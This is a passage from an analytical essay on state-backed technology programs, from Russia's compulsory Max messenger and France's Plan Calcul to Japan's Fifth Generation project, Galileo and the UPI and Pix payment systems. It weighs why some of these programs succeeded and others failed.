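| Chinese proposals to standards bodies | Grew first in methods that share one band | Grew equally in all fields |

The available evidence is mixed. TD-LTE inherited part of its design directly from TD-SCDMA, since the special time slot in which the network switches from sending to receiving has the same three parts in both. The firms' records, however, support the critics. Datang, which had staked the most on TD-SCDMA, remained a minor supplier and merged with another state company in 2018. Huawei, which had been building WCDMA networks abroad since 2003, became the world leader.

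TD-SCDMA probably taught Chinese firms something useful about one branch of radio engineering and about standards politics, but it is doubtful that they needed a compulsory national network to learn it. The design work came before the 2009 licences and cost a small fraction of what China Mobile then spent. A large trial network might have taught most of the same lessons, although the smaller market would have given chip makers even less reason to take part.

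### Max and its 90 million users

Russia's Max combines all the forms of compulsion. VK, a Russian social media company, released a test version in March 2025, and President Vladimir Putin signed a law that year creating a national messaging service. The authorities then made Max harder to avoid while they closed off its rivals:

| Date | What changed | Max's audience in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sellers must pre-install Max on new phones and tablets | 22.1 million a day (third quarter) |
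| February 2026 | Russia blocks WhatsApp | |
| March 2026 | Mass blocking of Telegram begins | |
| June 2026 | Apple removes Max from its App Store | 86.2 million over the month |
| August 2026 | Four large carriers stop charging for data used in Max | Nearly 70 million a day (late July) |
| October 2026 | | 90 million a day |

The first and last audience figures come from Коммерсантъ's *Max в третьем квартале заработал 700 млн рублей* (2026), which cites VK's estimates based on data from the audience research firm Mediascope. The monthly figure comes from Проскура's *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (2026), and the July figure comes from The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

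In October 2026 the Kremlin official Sergei Kiriyenko gave an even higher figure of more than 140 million Max users, according to РИА Новости's *Кириенко рассказал о популярности мессенджера "Макс"* (2026). That would be almost the whole population of Russia. A week earlier, *Новый рекорд* (Вишневская, 2026), an article on the state outlet RT, had reported 140 million downloads, which is far more plausible because one person can download an app on several phones.

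People use the app as well as install it. RT reports 1.9 billion messages and 34 million calls a day, or about 21 messages per daily user and one call for every two or three daily users. In Вечерняя Казань's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*, Alexei Klontsak, a deputy digital minister in Tatarstan, accepts that the audience is a result of the restrictions but argues that so many people would not use a thoroughly inconvenient service. His argument shows only that Max works well enough to carry a conversation, because a parent whose child's school has moved to Max will put up with a good deal of inconvenience.

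The Russian government has made civil servants, state companies and schools move their communications to Max, a state-backed messenger, according to Channels Television's *Apple Removes Russia's State-Backed Messenger From App Store* (2026). *The Max Messenger* (2026), InterSecLab's nine-week technical study of the app, adds that Russians increasingly need it for public services, including enrolling a child in school. The study found that VK's servers can read every message, and that Max refuses to work when it detects a VPN (a program that hides a user's traffic and so gets around blocks) on the phone. It found no evidence that VK or the state had used these powers against any particular person. But the VPN check makes it harder to use rival messengers, because the same phone can't easily run both Max and the VPN needed to reach them.

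Many Russians go to that trouble anyway, and some keep several phones, according to Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026). BFM.ru's *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* reports that by October 2026 WhatsApp had lost only a third of its pre-block Russian users, and that its audience had been growing again since July. The two-thirds who still found WhatsApp worth the trouble are better evidence of what people prefer than Max's 90 million.

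Telegram's numbers are less clear. According to the same report, it grew by 26 percent in a year, but BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут*, from July, reports that its daily reach fell by half between January and May. The two reports cover different periods and may not measure the same thing.

Max has also left Russia exposed to foreign companies. The government wanted a messenger beyond foreign control, but Max runs on Apple's and Google's operating systems. The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026) reports that when Apple removed the app, it also cut off the notifications that alert iPhone owners to calls and messages. The European Union sanctioned VK in July, and Max disappeared from Google's app store as well. Российская газета's *MAX и VK удалили из магазинов приложений* (2026) explains that installed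 copies still worked and that Android owners could use other stores, including the Russian RuStore. Max's daily audience kept growing after this, so the removals did limited harm.

### Search engines that nobody had to use

China and Russia have also launched national services without forcing people to use them. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, opened a search engine in 2010 and renamed it Jike the next year. Deng Yaping, a former Olympic table tennis champion, ran it. Google had just moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong, but most of the users it lost went to Baidu, a private Chinese company that already led the market. Jike never gained a significant market share, and in 2014 it merged with a search engine from the state news agency Xinhua.

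Russia's attempt began that same year, when the state-controlled telephone company Rostelecom launched a search engine called Sputnik. Russians already had Google and a successful domestic search engine, Yandex. Sputnik's share of searches stayed below 1 percent, and it closed in 2020.

Neither case shows that a newcomer had no chance. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 started a search engine in 2012, made it the default in its own widely used browser, and had around a tenth of the market within weeks. Jike and Sputnik had state funding for servers and staff, but they had no such route to users and offered little that the established engines lacked. Users could get better answers just as quickly from other search engines.

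Russia restricted Max's rivals but left Google's search engine open to compete with Sputnik, which failed within six years. A fair guess is that without compulsion Max would have done better than Sputnik, because VK already had a large social network to draw users from, but would have stayed well short of 90 million users.

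## Catching up with foreign computer makers

A government can push people onto a national messenger, but it can't order a national manufacturer to match its foreign rivals. France, Britain and Japan each tried to help their computer makers catch up by supporting them until they could compete without help. The usual justification for such support is the infant-industry argument, which Alexander Hamilton made for American manufacturers in 1791.

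### The infant-industry argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Domestic firms are behind foreign ones, so they would lose money at world prices.
2. They will learn by producing, and their costs will fall.
3. Protection can end, because the firms will then survive without it.
4. The country's later gains will exceed what protection cost.

John Stuart Mill insisted that protection be temporary and that the protected industry become viable without it. Charles Bastable added that the gains from protection must be weighed against its costs. In *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, Melitz (2005) calls these combined requirements the Mill–Bastable test.

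Econlib's *Infant Industries and the Dubious Benefits of Barriers* uses the example of a rich country that can make a cell phone for $200 and a poor one that needs $1,000. Suppose the poor country shuts out imports and buys a million domestic phones a year, while their cost falls to $800, $600 and $400 in the next three years. Compared with importing, it pays an extra 800 + 600 + 400 + 200 = $2,000 million. What happens from the fifth year on decides whether that was worthwhile:

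- If the cost settles at $180, the country saves $20 million a year and needs 100 years to get its money back.
- If the cost settles at $80, it saves $120 million a year and needs about 17 years, ignoring interest.

The industry passes Mill's test in both cases, but only the second has a reasonable chance of passing Bastable's.

Many new businesses lose money at first and private investors cover the losses, so being behind does not by itself justify public help. Econlib's *Mises Contra Kealey* argues that anyone who really believes costs will fall should start the business and carry the losses. One reply, in an economics textbook from Macmillan, is that banks may refuse to lend to a small and inexperienced firm. A better reply is that much of what a firm learns benefits other firms. If engineers trained at one computer maker leave for another, the first has paid for skills that its competitor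 uses, so each firm will invest too little. Melitz bases his case for protection on this kind of learning.

However, production doesn't guarantee learning, and a firm with captive customers has less reason to learn. Melitz also assumes that knowledge spreads freely within a country and not at all across its borders. Where engineers can learn from foreign machines, licences or jobs abroad, the case for making everything at home is weaker. A government can also pay for research and training directly instead of subsidizing output.

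Ending protection is difficult even when the economic case for doing so is clear. Closing a failing firm puts identifiable people out of work, while the cost of another year's subsidy is spread over all taxpayers. Ministers who chose the firm would also have to admit a mistake. *Infant Industry*, an encyclopedia article, describes two cases in which governments continued protection against sound economic advice because they wanted to keep national champions alive. Melitz sees an advantage in import quotas because their protective effect shrinks automatically as domestic firms improve, whereas governments have to decide to cut a tariff or subsidy.

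The gains may also be smaller than expected, because governments tend to favor the same growing industries at the same time. Competition among them will then reduce the export profits that each government planned for.

Recent evidence partly supports the argument. Réka Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared French regions during Napoleon's blockade of British trade. Regions better shielded from British competition mechanized cotton spinning faster, and the benefits lasted long after the wars. Nathan Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, found that the heavy industries South Korea promoted from 1973 to 1979 outgrew its other manufacturing and kept their gains. Napoleon's defeat ended the first policy and President Park Chung Hee's assassination ended the second, so neither case shows that governments can withdraw support on schedule. Barwick, Kalouptsidi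 and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, found that shipbuilding subsidies greatly increased China's share of the world market but also left it with a fragmented industry and idle shipyards.

Melitz's model assumes that the foreign industry is mature and its costs stay constant, which leaves out a difficulty that matters a great deal in computing. If the foreign phone instead gets 20 percent cheaper every year, it costs about $82 in the fifth year, and the $80 domestic phone saves $2 rather than $120. This is the moving-target problem, in which a plan's goal stays fixed for years while rivals improve every year. If rivals improve at a yearly rate g and the plan takes n years, the new product must be (1 + g)ⁿ times as good as today's best to match theirs. At 40 percent a year, that means 3.8 times as good after four years and 29 times after ten.

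### Plan Calcul

France had two reasons to want its own computer industry in the mid-1960s. In 1964 its leading computer maker, Bull, ran out of money, and the government reluctantly let America's General Electric take control of most of the business. Around the same time, the US government refused to license the export of the Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer, to France's atomic energy commission, which wanted such machines for work on a hydrogen bomb. The resulting fears about industry and defense called for different remedies, because a country can secure a few very large computers for its weapons laboratories without having a company that sells ordinary ones to banks.

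Two smaller French computer makers, CAE and SEA, were still in business after the takeover, so Bull's own history exaggerates in describing French computing at that point as almost non-existent. The government adopted Plan Calcul in July 1966, and under it the two companies merged at the end of the year to form the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). The state financed CII's research and steered public orders to it. The plan also produced a separate company, SPERAC, to make peripherals such as printers and disk drives, and the research institute that later housed Cyclades.

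CII's first large computer was the Sigma 7, an American design it built under licence from Scientific Data Systems of California. It then developed its own Iris series. This was a sensible way to learn, but it was slow to give France the independence President Charles de Gaulle wanted. France tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968, before CII had delivered a French-designed machine comparable to the Control Data 6600.

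CII also remained heavily dependent on the state. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the program's archives, finds that the government had meant to avoid an "arsenal system" but ended up as the program's funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII's sales to ministries, like the user numbers of a compulsory messenger, were therefore poor evidence that its machines were catching up with IBM's.

The small French market was another handicap, because CII could not spread the cost of designing a computer over customers around the world as IBM could. So in 1973 it joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a venture called Unidata. The three agreed to sell a common range of compatible computers and divided the work of developing it. Unidata offered CII a larger market without putting it under American ownership, and had products on sale within about two years.

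The Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, a major shareholder in CII, competed with Siemens in other markets and disliked the Unidata alliance. In the 1974 reorganization, Unidata also lost its official backer, the office that had run Plan Calcul and sponsored Cyclades. In May 1975 the new government chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, the old Bull business that Honeywell, another American company, had taken over from General Electric. Siemens and Philips had not agreed to this, and Unidata broke up. Philips withdrew from large computers, and Siemens later bought its biggest models from Fujitsu of Japan. Unidata closed too early for anyone to know whether its computers would have sold well enough to challenge IBM.

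Time magazine described the merger as the end of a nearly nine-year pursuit of a chimera. French shareholders held 53 percent of the new company, CII-Honeywell Bull, so the magazine's description of the merger as an American takeover was misleading. But the company still depended on Honeywell's technology and on the state, which promised 1.2 billion francs in subsidies over four years, along with public orders.

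The government nationalized Bull in 1982, just before the company failed to win most of the market for Minitel's private servers, and put in about 11 billion francs of new capital in the early 1990s. In 2025 the state agreed to buy the supercomputer business that had grown out of Bull from Atos, the company's later owner. France did acquire skilled engineers and a research institute, and Bull still builds some of Europe's largest computers. Judged as infant-industry support, however, the policy failed Mill's test, because the state was still supporting the industry after sixty years.

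French peripherals are a useful comparison because the same government dealt with them in the same years. According to Mounier-Kuhn, in *Les périphériques, un objet central*, calls for tenders and a variety of possible suppliers kept this market competitive. SPERAC, the closest to a national champion, did not last long, while other firms fared better. Competition was probably only part of the reason, since peripherals were easier to make than whole computers and a small firm could specialize in one type.

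### Britain's ICL

Britain also created a national champion by merging companies. In 1968 the government backed the merger that formed International Computers Limited (ICL) with £17 million in research grants and share capital, and then favored ICL in public purchasing. ICL did better than CII for a time. It had more customers, exported to many Commonwealth countries, and launched an ambitious range of its own, the 2900 series, in 1974.

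In 1981 ICL came close to collapse, and Margaret Thatcher's government, which disliked industrial subsidies, guaranteed £200 million of its loans. ICL cut its costs and turned to Fujitsu for advanced chips. Fujitsu bought 80 percent of the company in 1990 and dropped the ICL name in 2002. Public support had given Britain a substantial computer maker for about two decades, but the company never reached the scale it needed.

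Fujitsu is the best counterexample to Europe's poor record. Japan restricted computer imports and foreign investment until the mid-1970s, which protected Fujitsu as it grew. Unlike CII and ICL, Fujitsu had strong domestic competitors, including Hitachi and NEC, so protection did not guarantee it customers.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

By 1980 the Japanese makers had largely caught up with IBM in existing kinds of computer, and their government wanted them to lead in the next kind. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the ten-year Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense integrated circuits. The computer scientist John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) described the project as an attempt to break Japan's habit of copying. The planners also had a commercial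 motive, and Creative Computing (1984) quotes them as expecting the project to give the country "bargaining power".

The new computers would reason with stored knowledge instead of mainly doing arithmetic. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) gave machine translation as a typical use. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed research at ICOT, the institute that MITI set up for the project, and chose logic programming as the project's basis. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Anna is Ben's parent, that Ben is Clara's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Anna is Clara's grandparent. ICOT measured the speed of its machines in logical inferences per second, counting each application of a rule as one inference.

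*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's budget at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. Most came from the computer companies for three years at a time. IBM was spending several billion dollars a year on research and development, so the project was much smaller than its reputation abroad suggested.

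ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* divides the work into three stages:

1. The researchers first developed sequential computers, which make one inference after another. These included the PSI, a workstation designed for logic programs.
2. They then moved to parallel computers, in which many processors work on parts of the same problem.
3. Finally they completed the parallel inference machines (PIM), with about 1,000 processors in all, and wrote software for uses such as legal reasoning, genetics and theorem proving.

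ICOT also created a programming language for the parallel machines, KL1, and an operating system written in it.

The hardware exceeded its speed target. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (Warren) reports that when the project began, the best systems for Prolog, the main logic-programming language, managed 40,000 inferences per second. ICOT aimed for 100 million, and *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) reports a measured 150 million. That is a 3,750-fold increase, though Warren cautions that an inference in KL1 did somewhat less than one in Prolog. He compares the achievement to climbing Everest, which suggests that it was impressive but of limited practical use.

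Hardly anyone used the results. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that ICOT had demonstrated its applications but not put them into service. Japan's computer makers lost interest because customers saw little they could use and because the project relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, was disappointed that even the manufacturers that had supplied staff and built the hardware were not adopting the technology. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the economic impact "probably close to zero", although he expected it to grow and considered the project an outstanding scientific success.

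Most of these reviewers were sympathetic. Bibel admitted that his long involvement might have biased him, and Warren hoped to collaborate with ICOT's successor. Gallaire had run a similar laboratory, which Bull, ICL and Siemens had set up together. Their sympathy is a reason to discount their praise for the science somewhat, and to give more weight to their agreement that there was little practical use.

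### How ordinary processors caught up

Warren reports that by 1992 advanced commercial RISC processors, which execute simple instructions very quickly, equalled or beat the PSI workstations at the work ICOT had designed them for. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to the PIM if somebody moved ICOT's software onto them.

Mitsubishi's version of the parallel machine had 256 processors. If that version reached the 150 million inferences per second, each processor managed roughly 590,000, about 15 times the best speed of 1982. That is an improvement of about 31 percent a year over ten years, while ordinary microprocessors improved by about 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s. ICOT's impressive total came mostly from using many processors at once, which commercial manufacturers were also learning to do.

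The manufacturers sold the same processor to many customers, and part of the income paid for a new version every year or two, whereas each of ICOT's machines had only a few users. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that critics could fault ICOT for naively trying to leapfrog a technology that grew faster every year.

Bibel agreed that general-purpose machines could improve enough during the development of a specialized computer to erase its advantage, but he expected specialized computers to win eventually. He was partly right, since AI developers now depend on specialized accelerators. However, those chips do arithmetic rather than logic, and their large sales pay for frequent new designs.

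Warren also blamed the plan, arguing that nobody can lay down ten years of basic research in advance and that fixed phases and hardware deadlines had kept ICOT from changing direction. ICOT decided the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one, but it never reconsidered its most important choices, logic programming and special hardware. Gallaire and Bibel both admired this steadiness. It probably helped ICOT finish a difficult machine, but it also kept ICOT working on a machine that few people still needed.

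The project's choice of logic is easier to defend than its refusal to reconsider. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) argues that there was no alternative in 1982, when neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, were "a good seven years away". By his estimate, they arrived in 1989, when the project had three years left. MITI turned to them in its next program, Real World Computing. Treleaven found that program's plan almost identical to the old one, with "logic" changed to "neural networks".

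The project's most lasting benefit was probably the people it trained. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, describes engineers from rival companies talking to each other, using electronic mail and earning doctorates, all of which was unusual in Japanese industry at the time. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) credits the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. ICOT itself would have trained over 300, since it had about 100 at a time and they stayed for three years. Tick thought a permanent research institute could provide the same training without the pressure to produce advanced machines by a deadline.

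### The VLSI project

MITI had more success with an earlier project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip. The project began in 1976, when Japanese firms feared that IBM's next computers would use much denser memory chips than they could make. Five competitors took part: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba.

| | VLSI | Fifth Generation |
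|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–1980 | 1982–1992 |
| Cost | About ¥70 billion, some 40 percent of it public | ¥54 billion, nearly all public |
| Measurable target | Finer circuits and denser memory chips | 100 million logical inferences per second |
| Route to market | Five firms that already sold chips | No established product |
| Exports | Large and growing | Almost none |

The firms shared a laboratory of about 100 researchers for problems they all had, such as drawing finer lines on silicon. They did most of the remaining work separately and competed to sell the chips. By the end of 1981, Japanese companies had around 70 percent of the world market for the new 64-kilobit memory chips.

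Both projects met their measurable targets, but chip buyers wanted more memory for their money, while few computer buyers wanted more logical inferences per second. Exports tested the chip makers' progress in a way no ministry could, since an American computer company would not buy a Japanese chip just to please MITI. Because the chip makers also competed with one another, the whole effort did not have to fail when one firm made a wrong decision.

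The technology that the VLSI researchers were trying to match was also advancing quickly, with the capacity of memory chips quadrupling about every three years. But their project lasted only four years, and they were improving the same product as their rivals. Better materials or equipment from abroad could help them as much as anyone, whereas every faster American processor made ICOT's special hardware less valuable.

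It is uncertain how much credit MITI deserves for the chip makers' success. Its collaborative projects seemed important to many Western observers (Ray 1993), but Japanese firms already had about 40 percent of the market for the previous generation of memory chips in 1979, before the VLSI project could have had much effect on sales. The firms were also investing heavily on their own, and the national telephone company was supporting chip research. The project probably sped up an industry that was already catching up, a much easier task than those France gave CII and Japan gave ICOT.

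## State-built systems that lasted: satellite navigation and instant payments

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began service in December 2016, eight years late and far over budget. A delay like that would have ruined a computer project such as ICOT's. Yet billions of phones now use Galileo, and supporters of national AI programs cite it as a precedent. China's satellite navigation system, BeiDou, and the instant payment systems of India and Brazil also have enormous numbers of users.

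### Why Europe and China built their own satellites

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) began as a military system that civilians could use for free. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 meters, and reserved a more accurate signal for its own forces. When President Bill Clinton ended the practice, the typical error fell to around 10 meters overnight. The United States can still jam civilian GPS over a war zone while its forces keep using their encrypted signal.

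European governments disliked having airlines, banks and power grids depend on GPS, which a foreign military ran, though few seriously expected to lose access to it. Banks and grids use the satellites as clocks. The governments also wanted European firms to sell more satellites and receivers. American opposition probably helped the project. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defense ministers to object to Galileo's planned signals, and President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States. European transport ministers approved the project in March 2002.

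China had more reason to worry about relying on GPS. A retired Chinese colonel told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2009 that the military had lost track of two missiles during exercises near Taiwan in 1996, and that it suspected the United States of cutting off GPS. No American source has confirmed this, and the missiles may have failed for other reasons. China briefly took part in Europe's Galileo project, joining in 2003 and promising €200 million, but Europe kept it away from the sensitive parts, and China concentrated on its own system, BeiDou, instead. BeiDou began as a small test system in 2000, became a regional service in 2012 and went worldwide in 2020. China has not published a full account of the cost.

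Galileo's planners expected to spend a little over €3 billion, with private investors paying for two-thirds of the launch and construction phase. The investors would have had to earn their money back in competition with GPS, which was free. Talks with them collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the whole cost. In 2014 a rocket left two satellites in the wrong orbits. By 2020 public spending had passed €10 billion, about €22 per EU resident.

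### Receivers that use every system at once

A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts that into a distance, but its own cheap clock is slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second adds 300 meters. Each satellite therefore gives one equation:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

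The receiver has to find its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. A Galileo satellite adds another equation to those from GPS, after a small correction for the difference between the two systems' clocks. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed on compatible civilian signals at the same frequency, which lets one antenna and one chip receive both. BeiDou's newer satellites use that frequency too.

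In the terms used for Minitel's decline, the switching cost C was close to zero, because phones that added Galileo kept GPS. The gain G was small but positive, since extra satellites help between tall buildings, and it did not depend on how many other people had switched, because a broadcast works equally well for any number of receivers. A few chip makers could make the decision for everyone. Apple added Galileo to new iPhones in 2017, and the EU required it in new smartphones only from March 2022, when most already had it. China used more compulsion early on, requiring BeiDou equipment in many trucks and coaches from 2013.

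Voluntary use is an odd measure of Galileo, because hardly any phone owner knowingly chose it. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, most people noticed nothing, since their receivers kept using the other systems. Galileo is more of a backup. If the United States switched off civilian GPS, most recent phones would still find their position, which is a larger reduction in foreign dependence than Minitel or Plan Calcul achieved. But many aircraft and older industrial clocks use only GPS, and one cheap jammer can block all the systems that share a frequency.

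### How UPI and Pix move money

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened in 2016, is state-built only in a loose sense. A group of banks owns its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), but the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, helped set up NPCI and regulates it, and the government has controlled what UPI may charge. Brazil's Pix is more clearly state-built. The Next Web's *Brazil’s Pix becomes a trade flashpoint with the US* (2026) describes it as a free network that the country's central bank built, launched in November 2020 and still operates.

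Suppose a customer buys lunch by scanning a code on the counter:

| Stage | UPI | Pix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the payment | The customer scans the code with any UPI app, which reads an address such as shop@bank | The customer scans the code with a bank's or payment company's app |
| Finding the account | NPCI asks the institution that issued the address which account it stands for | The customer's bank checks the details, using the central bank's directory if the code contains a Pix key |
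| Approval | The customer enters a PIN, which the app encrypts for the customer's bank | The customer confirms with the bank's own password or a fingerprint |
| Moving the money | NPCI tells the customer's bank to take out the money and the shop's bank to add it | The central bank moves money between the two banks' accounts, and the shop's bank credits the shop |
| Settling between banks | The banks settle what they owe each other later, in batches, at the central bank | Nothing remains to settle |

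Both payments take a few seconds. A Pix key can be a phone number, an email address or a tax number, so friends can pay each other without exchanging bank details. The main difference is who supplies the app. Most Brazilians use the app of the bank or payment company that holds their money. In India, a non-bank company can offer an app that works with accounts at hundreds of banks, as long as it connects through a partner bank.

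UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *UPI Hits Record 824 Million Daily Transactions In November*. That is 824 million a day, up from 149 million in January 2022. The average payment was 1,259 rupees, 30 percent less than in January 2022, because people increasingly use UPI for small purchases. The central bank's figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026) show the same pattern. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7 percent of India's recorded payments by number but only 9.6 percent by value, since companies and banks send their largest sums through another system. (None of these shares include cash.)

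Pix handled 76 billion payments between January and October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* (2026). That is 250 million a day, fewer than UPI, but Brazil has about a seventh of India's population. Brazilians make roughly 1.2 Pix payments per person per day, compared with about 0.6 UPI payments for Indians. In October, 45 percent of Pix payments went from individuals to companies, so Pix is no longer mainly a way to send money to friends and relatives.

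### Who had to join, and who pays

A payment network starts with the same problem Minitel had, because people have little reason to join until others have. Brazil solved this by requiring every institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to offer Pix from the start, so most adults with a bank account could use it on the first day. The requirement did not apply to customers, who could still pay by card, cash or bank transfer, so their use of Pix is much better evidence of its quality than use of Russia's Max messenger is of Max's.

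India relied less on orders to banks. UPI started with 21 banks, and others joined as customers asked for it. In November 2016 the government withdrew banknotes that made up 86 percent of the cash in circulation, which pushed people toward electronic payments of every kind. But UPI handled only about 2 million payments that December. A year later it handled 145 million, after PhonePe, Google and Paytm had begun promoting it in their apps. From 2020 the government also required businesses with annual sales above 500 million rupees to accept UPI.

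Individuals pay nothing to send ordinary payments through either system. Brazilian banks may charge businesses for receiving Pix, and an early estimate put the average cost at about 0.2 percent of the payment, compared with roughly 1 percent for a debit card. Indian law has barred merchant fees since January 2020. The government has instead paid banks and apps an annual incentive, which was about 36 billion rupees for the financial year 2023–24. That is about 0.28 rupees, or a third of a US cent, for each of that year's 131 billion UPI payments.

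The Indian government had long rejected any charge on UPI, as Mondal (2026), in *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee*, explains, but in September 2026 NPCI announced one. The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026) sets out the terms. Merchants would pay 0.4 percent on most payments above 2,000 rupees, up to a maximum of 300 rupees, while payments between individuals stayed free. On a purchase of 5,000 rupees the fee would be 20 rupees:

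- The customer's bank would receive 8 rupees.
- The payment gateways would receive 6.
- The app would receive 4.
- The app's partner bank would receive 2.

Business Standard's *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026) reports that the fee should affect only 4 percent of merchant payments. Traders and opposition politicians still objected, and two days before the fee was due to start on October 15, NPCI postponed it until after Diwali, which fell on November 8. As of December 1, Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported no new date. India easily made its payment network free but has struggled to start charging for it, even though the banks and apps in the system want a steadier income than an annual subsidy.

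### American apps on an Indian network

Two apps controlled by American companies, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, carry most of UPI's traffic. Their combined share was 77 percent in October 2026, down from 85.1 percent two years earlier, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). In 2020 NPCI announced that no app should handle more than 30 percent of UPI payments. It has postponed enforcement twice, and the current deadline is December 31, 2026. Both apps are still above the limit. At the end of November it was unclear whether NPCI would enforce the deadline, and the delay to the fee had made its decision harder to predict.

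The fee would also send money abroad. If PhonePe and Google Pay handled 77 percent of the payments that incur it, they would receive about 15 percent of all fees (77 percent of the apps' one-fifth share). Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) reports that Randeep Surjewala, of the opposition Congress party, instead wanted the government to charge dominant foreign companies for taking part.

If both companies withdrew, customers' money would be safe because it stays in Indian banks, and shops' codes would work with any other UPI app. Customers could download another app and register the same account in a few minutes. But the two companies' apps carried about 633 million payments a day in October, while the rest carried 189 million. The remaining apps would suddenly have to handle more than four times their usual traffic, and some would probably fail at first. A withdrawal would therefore make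 payments less convenient for a few days or weeks, but India depends much less on foreign firms for the network itself.

### The American case against Pix

In July 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices that burden its commerce. The investigation covered electronic payments, digital trade, preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. On June 1, 2026, USTR (2026) found Brazil's practices in these areas unreasonable. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts more than twenty mentions of Pix in the determination and thinks this may be the first Section 301 case against a country's domestic payment system.

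American card networks had made the underlying complaints for years. CFI.co's *Free, Capped and Contagious* (2026) lists them: the state prices Pix below cost, the central bank both runs Pix and regulates its competitors, and the rules force banks to join and to display Pix prominently. The Government of Brazil (2026) rejected the findings. It replied that Pix increases competition and does not exclude foreign companies, as Moraes (2026) describes in *Brasil rebate críticas ao Pix e pede aos EUA suspensão do tarifaço*.

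The most serious of these complaints is about the central bank's double role. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, the bank suspended WhatsApp's newly launched payment service in Brazil, and it didn't allow the service back until the following year. The bank may have had good regulatory reasons, but an operator that can stop a competitor will attract suspicion. The argument that Pix has shut American companies out of the market is weaker, because Brazilians' spending on credit cards, mostly through Visa and Mastercard, has kept growing since 2020.

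On July 15, 2026, USTR announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later. Nobody can say how much of the tariff is due to Pix, because USTR imposed it in response to all the complaints together. On November 25, USTR proposed a further 10 percent on finished aircraft and higher duties on sugar. Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026) quotes Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying the measures should "help bring Brazil to the table". Brazil's government replied that Washington was trying to make it change its rules on Pix and digital commerce, and that it would not yield, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026). The new duties were still a proposal in early December. The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) gives December 30 as the comment deadline,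 and USTR has scheduled a hearing for January 14, 2027.

Pix has kept growing during the dispute. Brazilian exporters, who had no part in designing it, now bear part of the cost of keeping it unchanged.

### Four explanations for survival

Galileo's services and UPI have both been open for ten years. Minitel's busiest year, 1993, came ten years after its rollout began, so it is a little early to say that any of these systems has lasted. They have at least got through the stage at which Prestel, Jike and Sputnik failed. Four explanations are plausible, and each should also hold up against the failures:

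| Explanation | Survivors that had it | Survivors that did not | Had it, but failed or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing specification | Galileo, BeiDou, UPI, Pix | None | SEED |
| Compatibility with rivals | Galileo, BeiDou; UPI and Pix in part | None | Jike, Sputnik |
| Public core with private services | UPI, Pix; Galileo and BeiDou loosely | None | Minitel |
| A threat of denial that was believed | BeiDou; Galileo in part | UPI, Pix | Plan Calcul, SEED |

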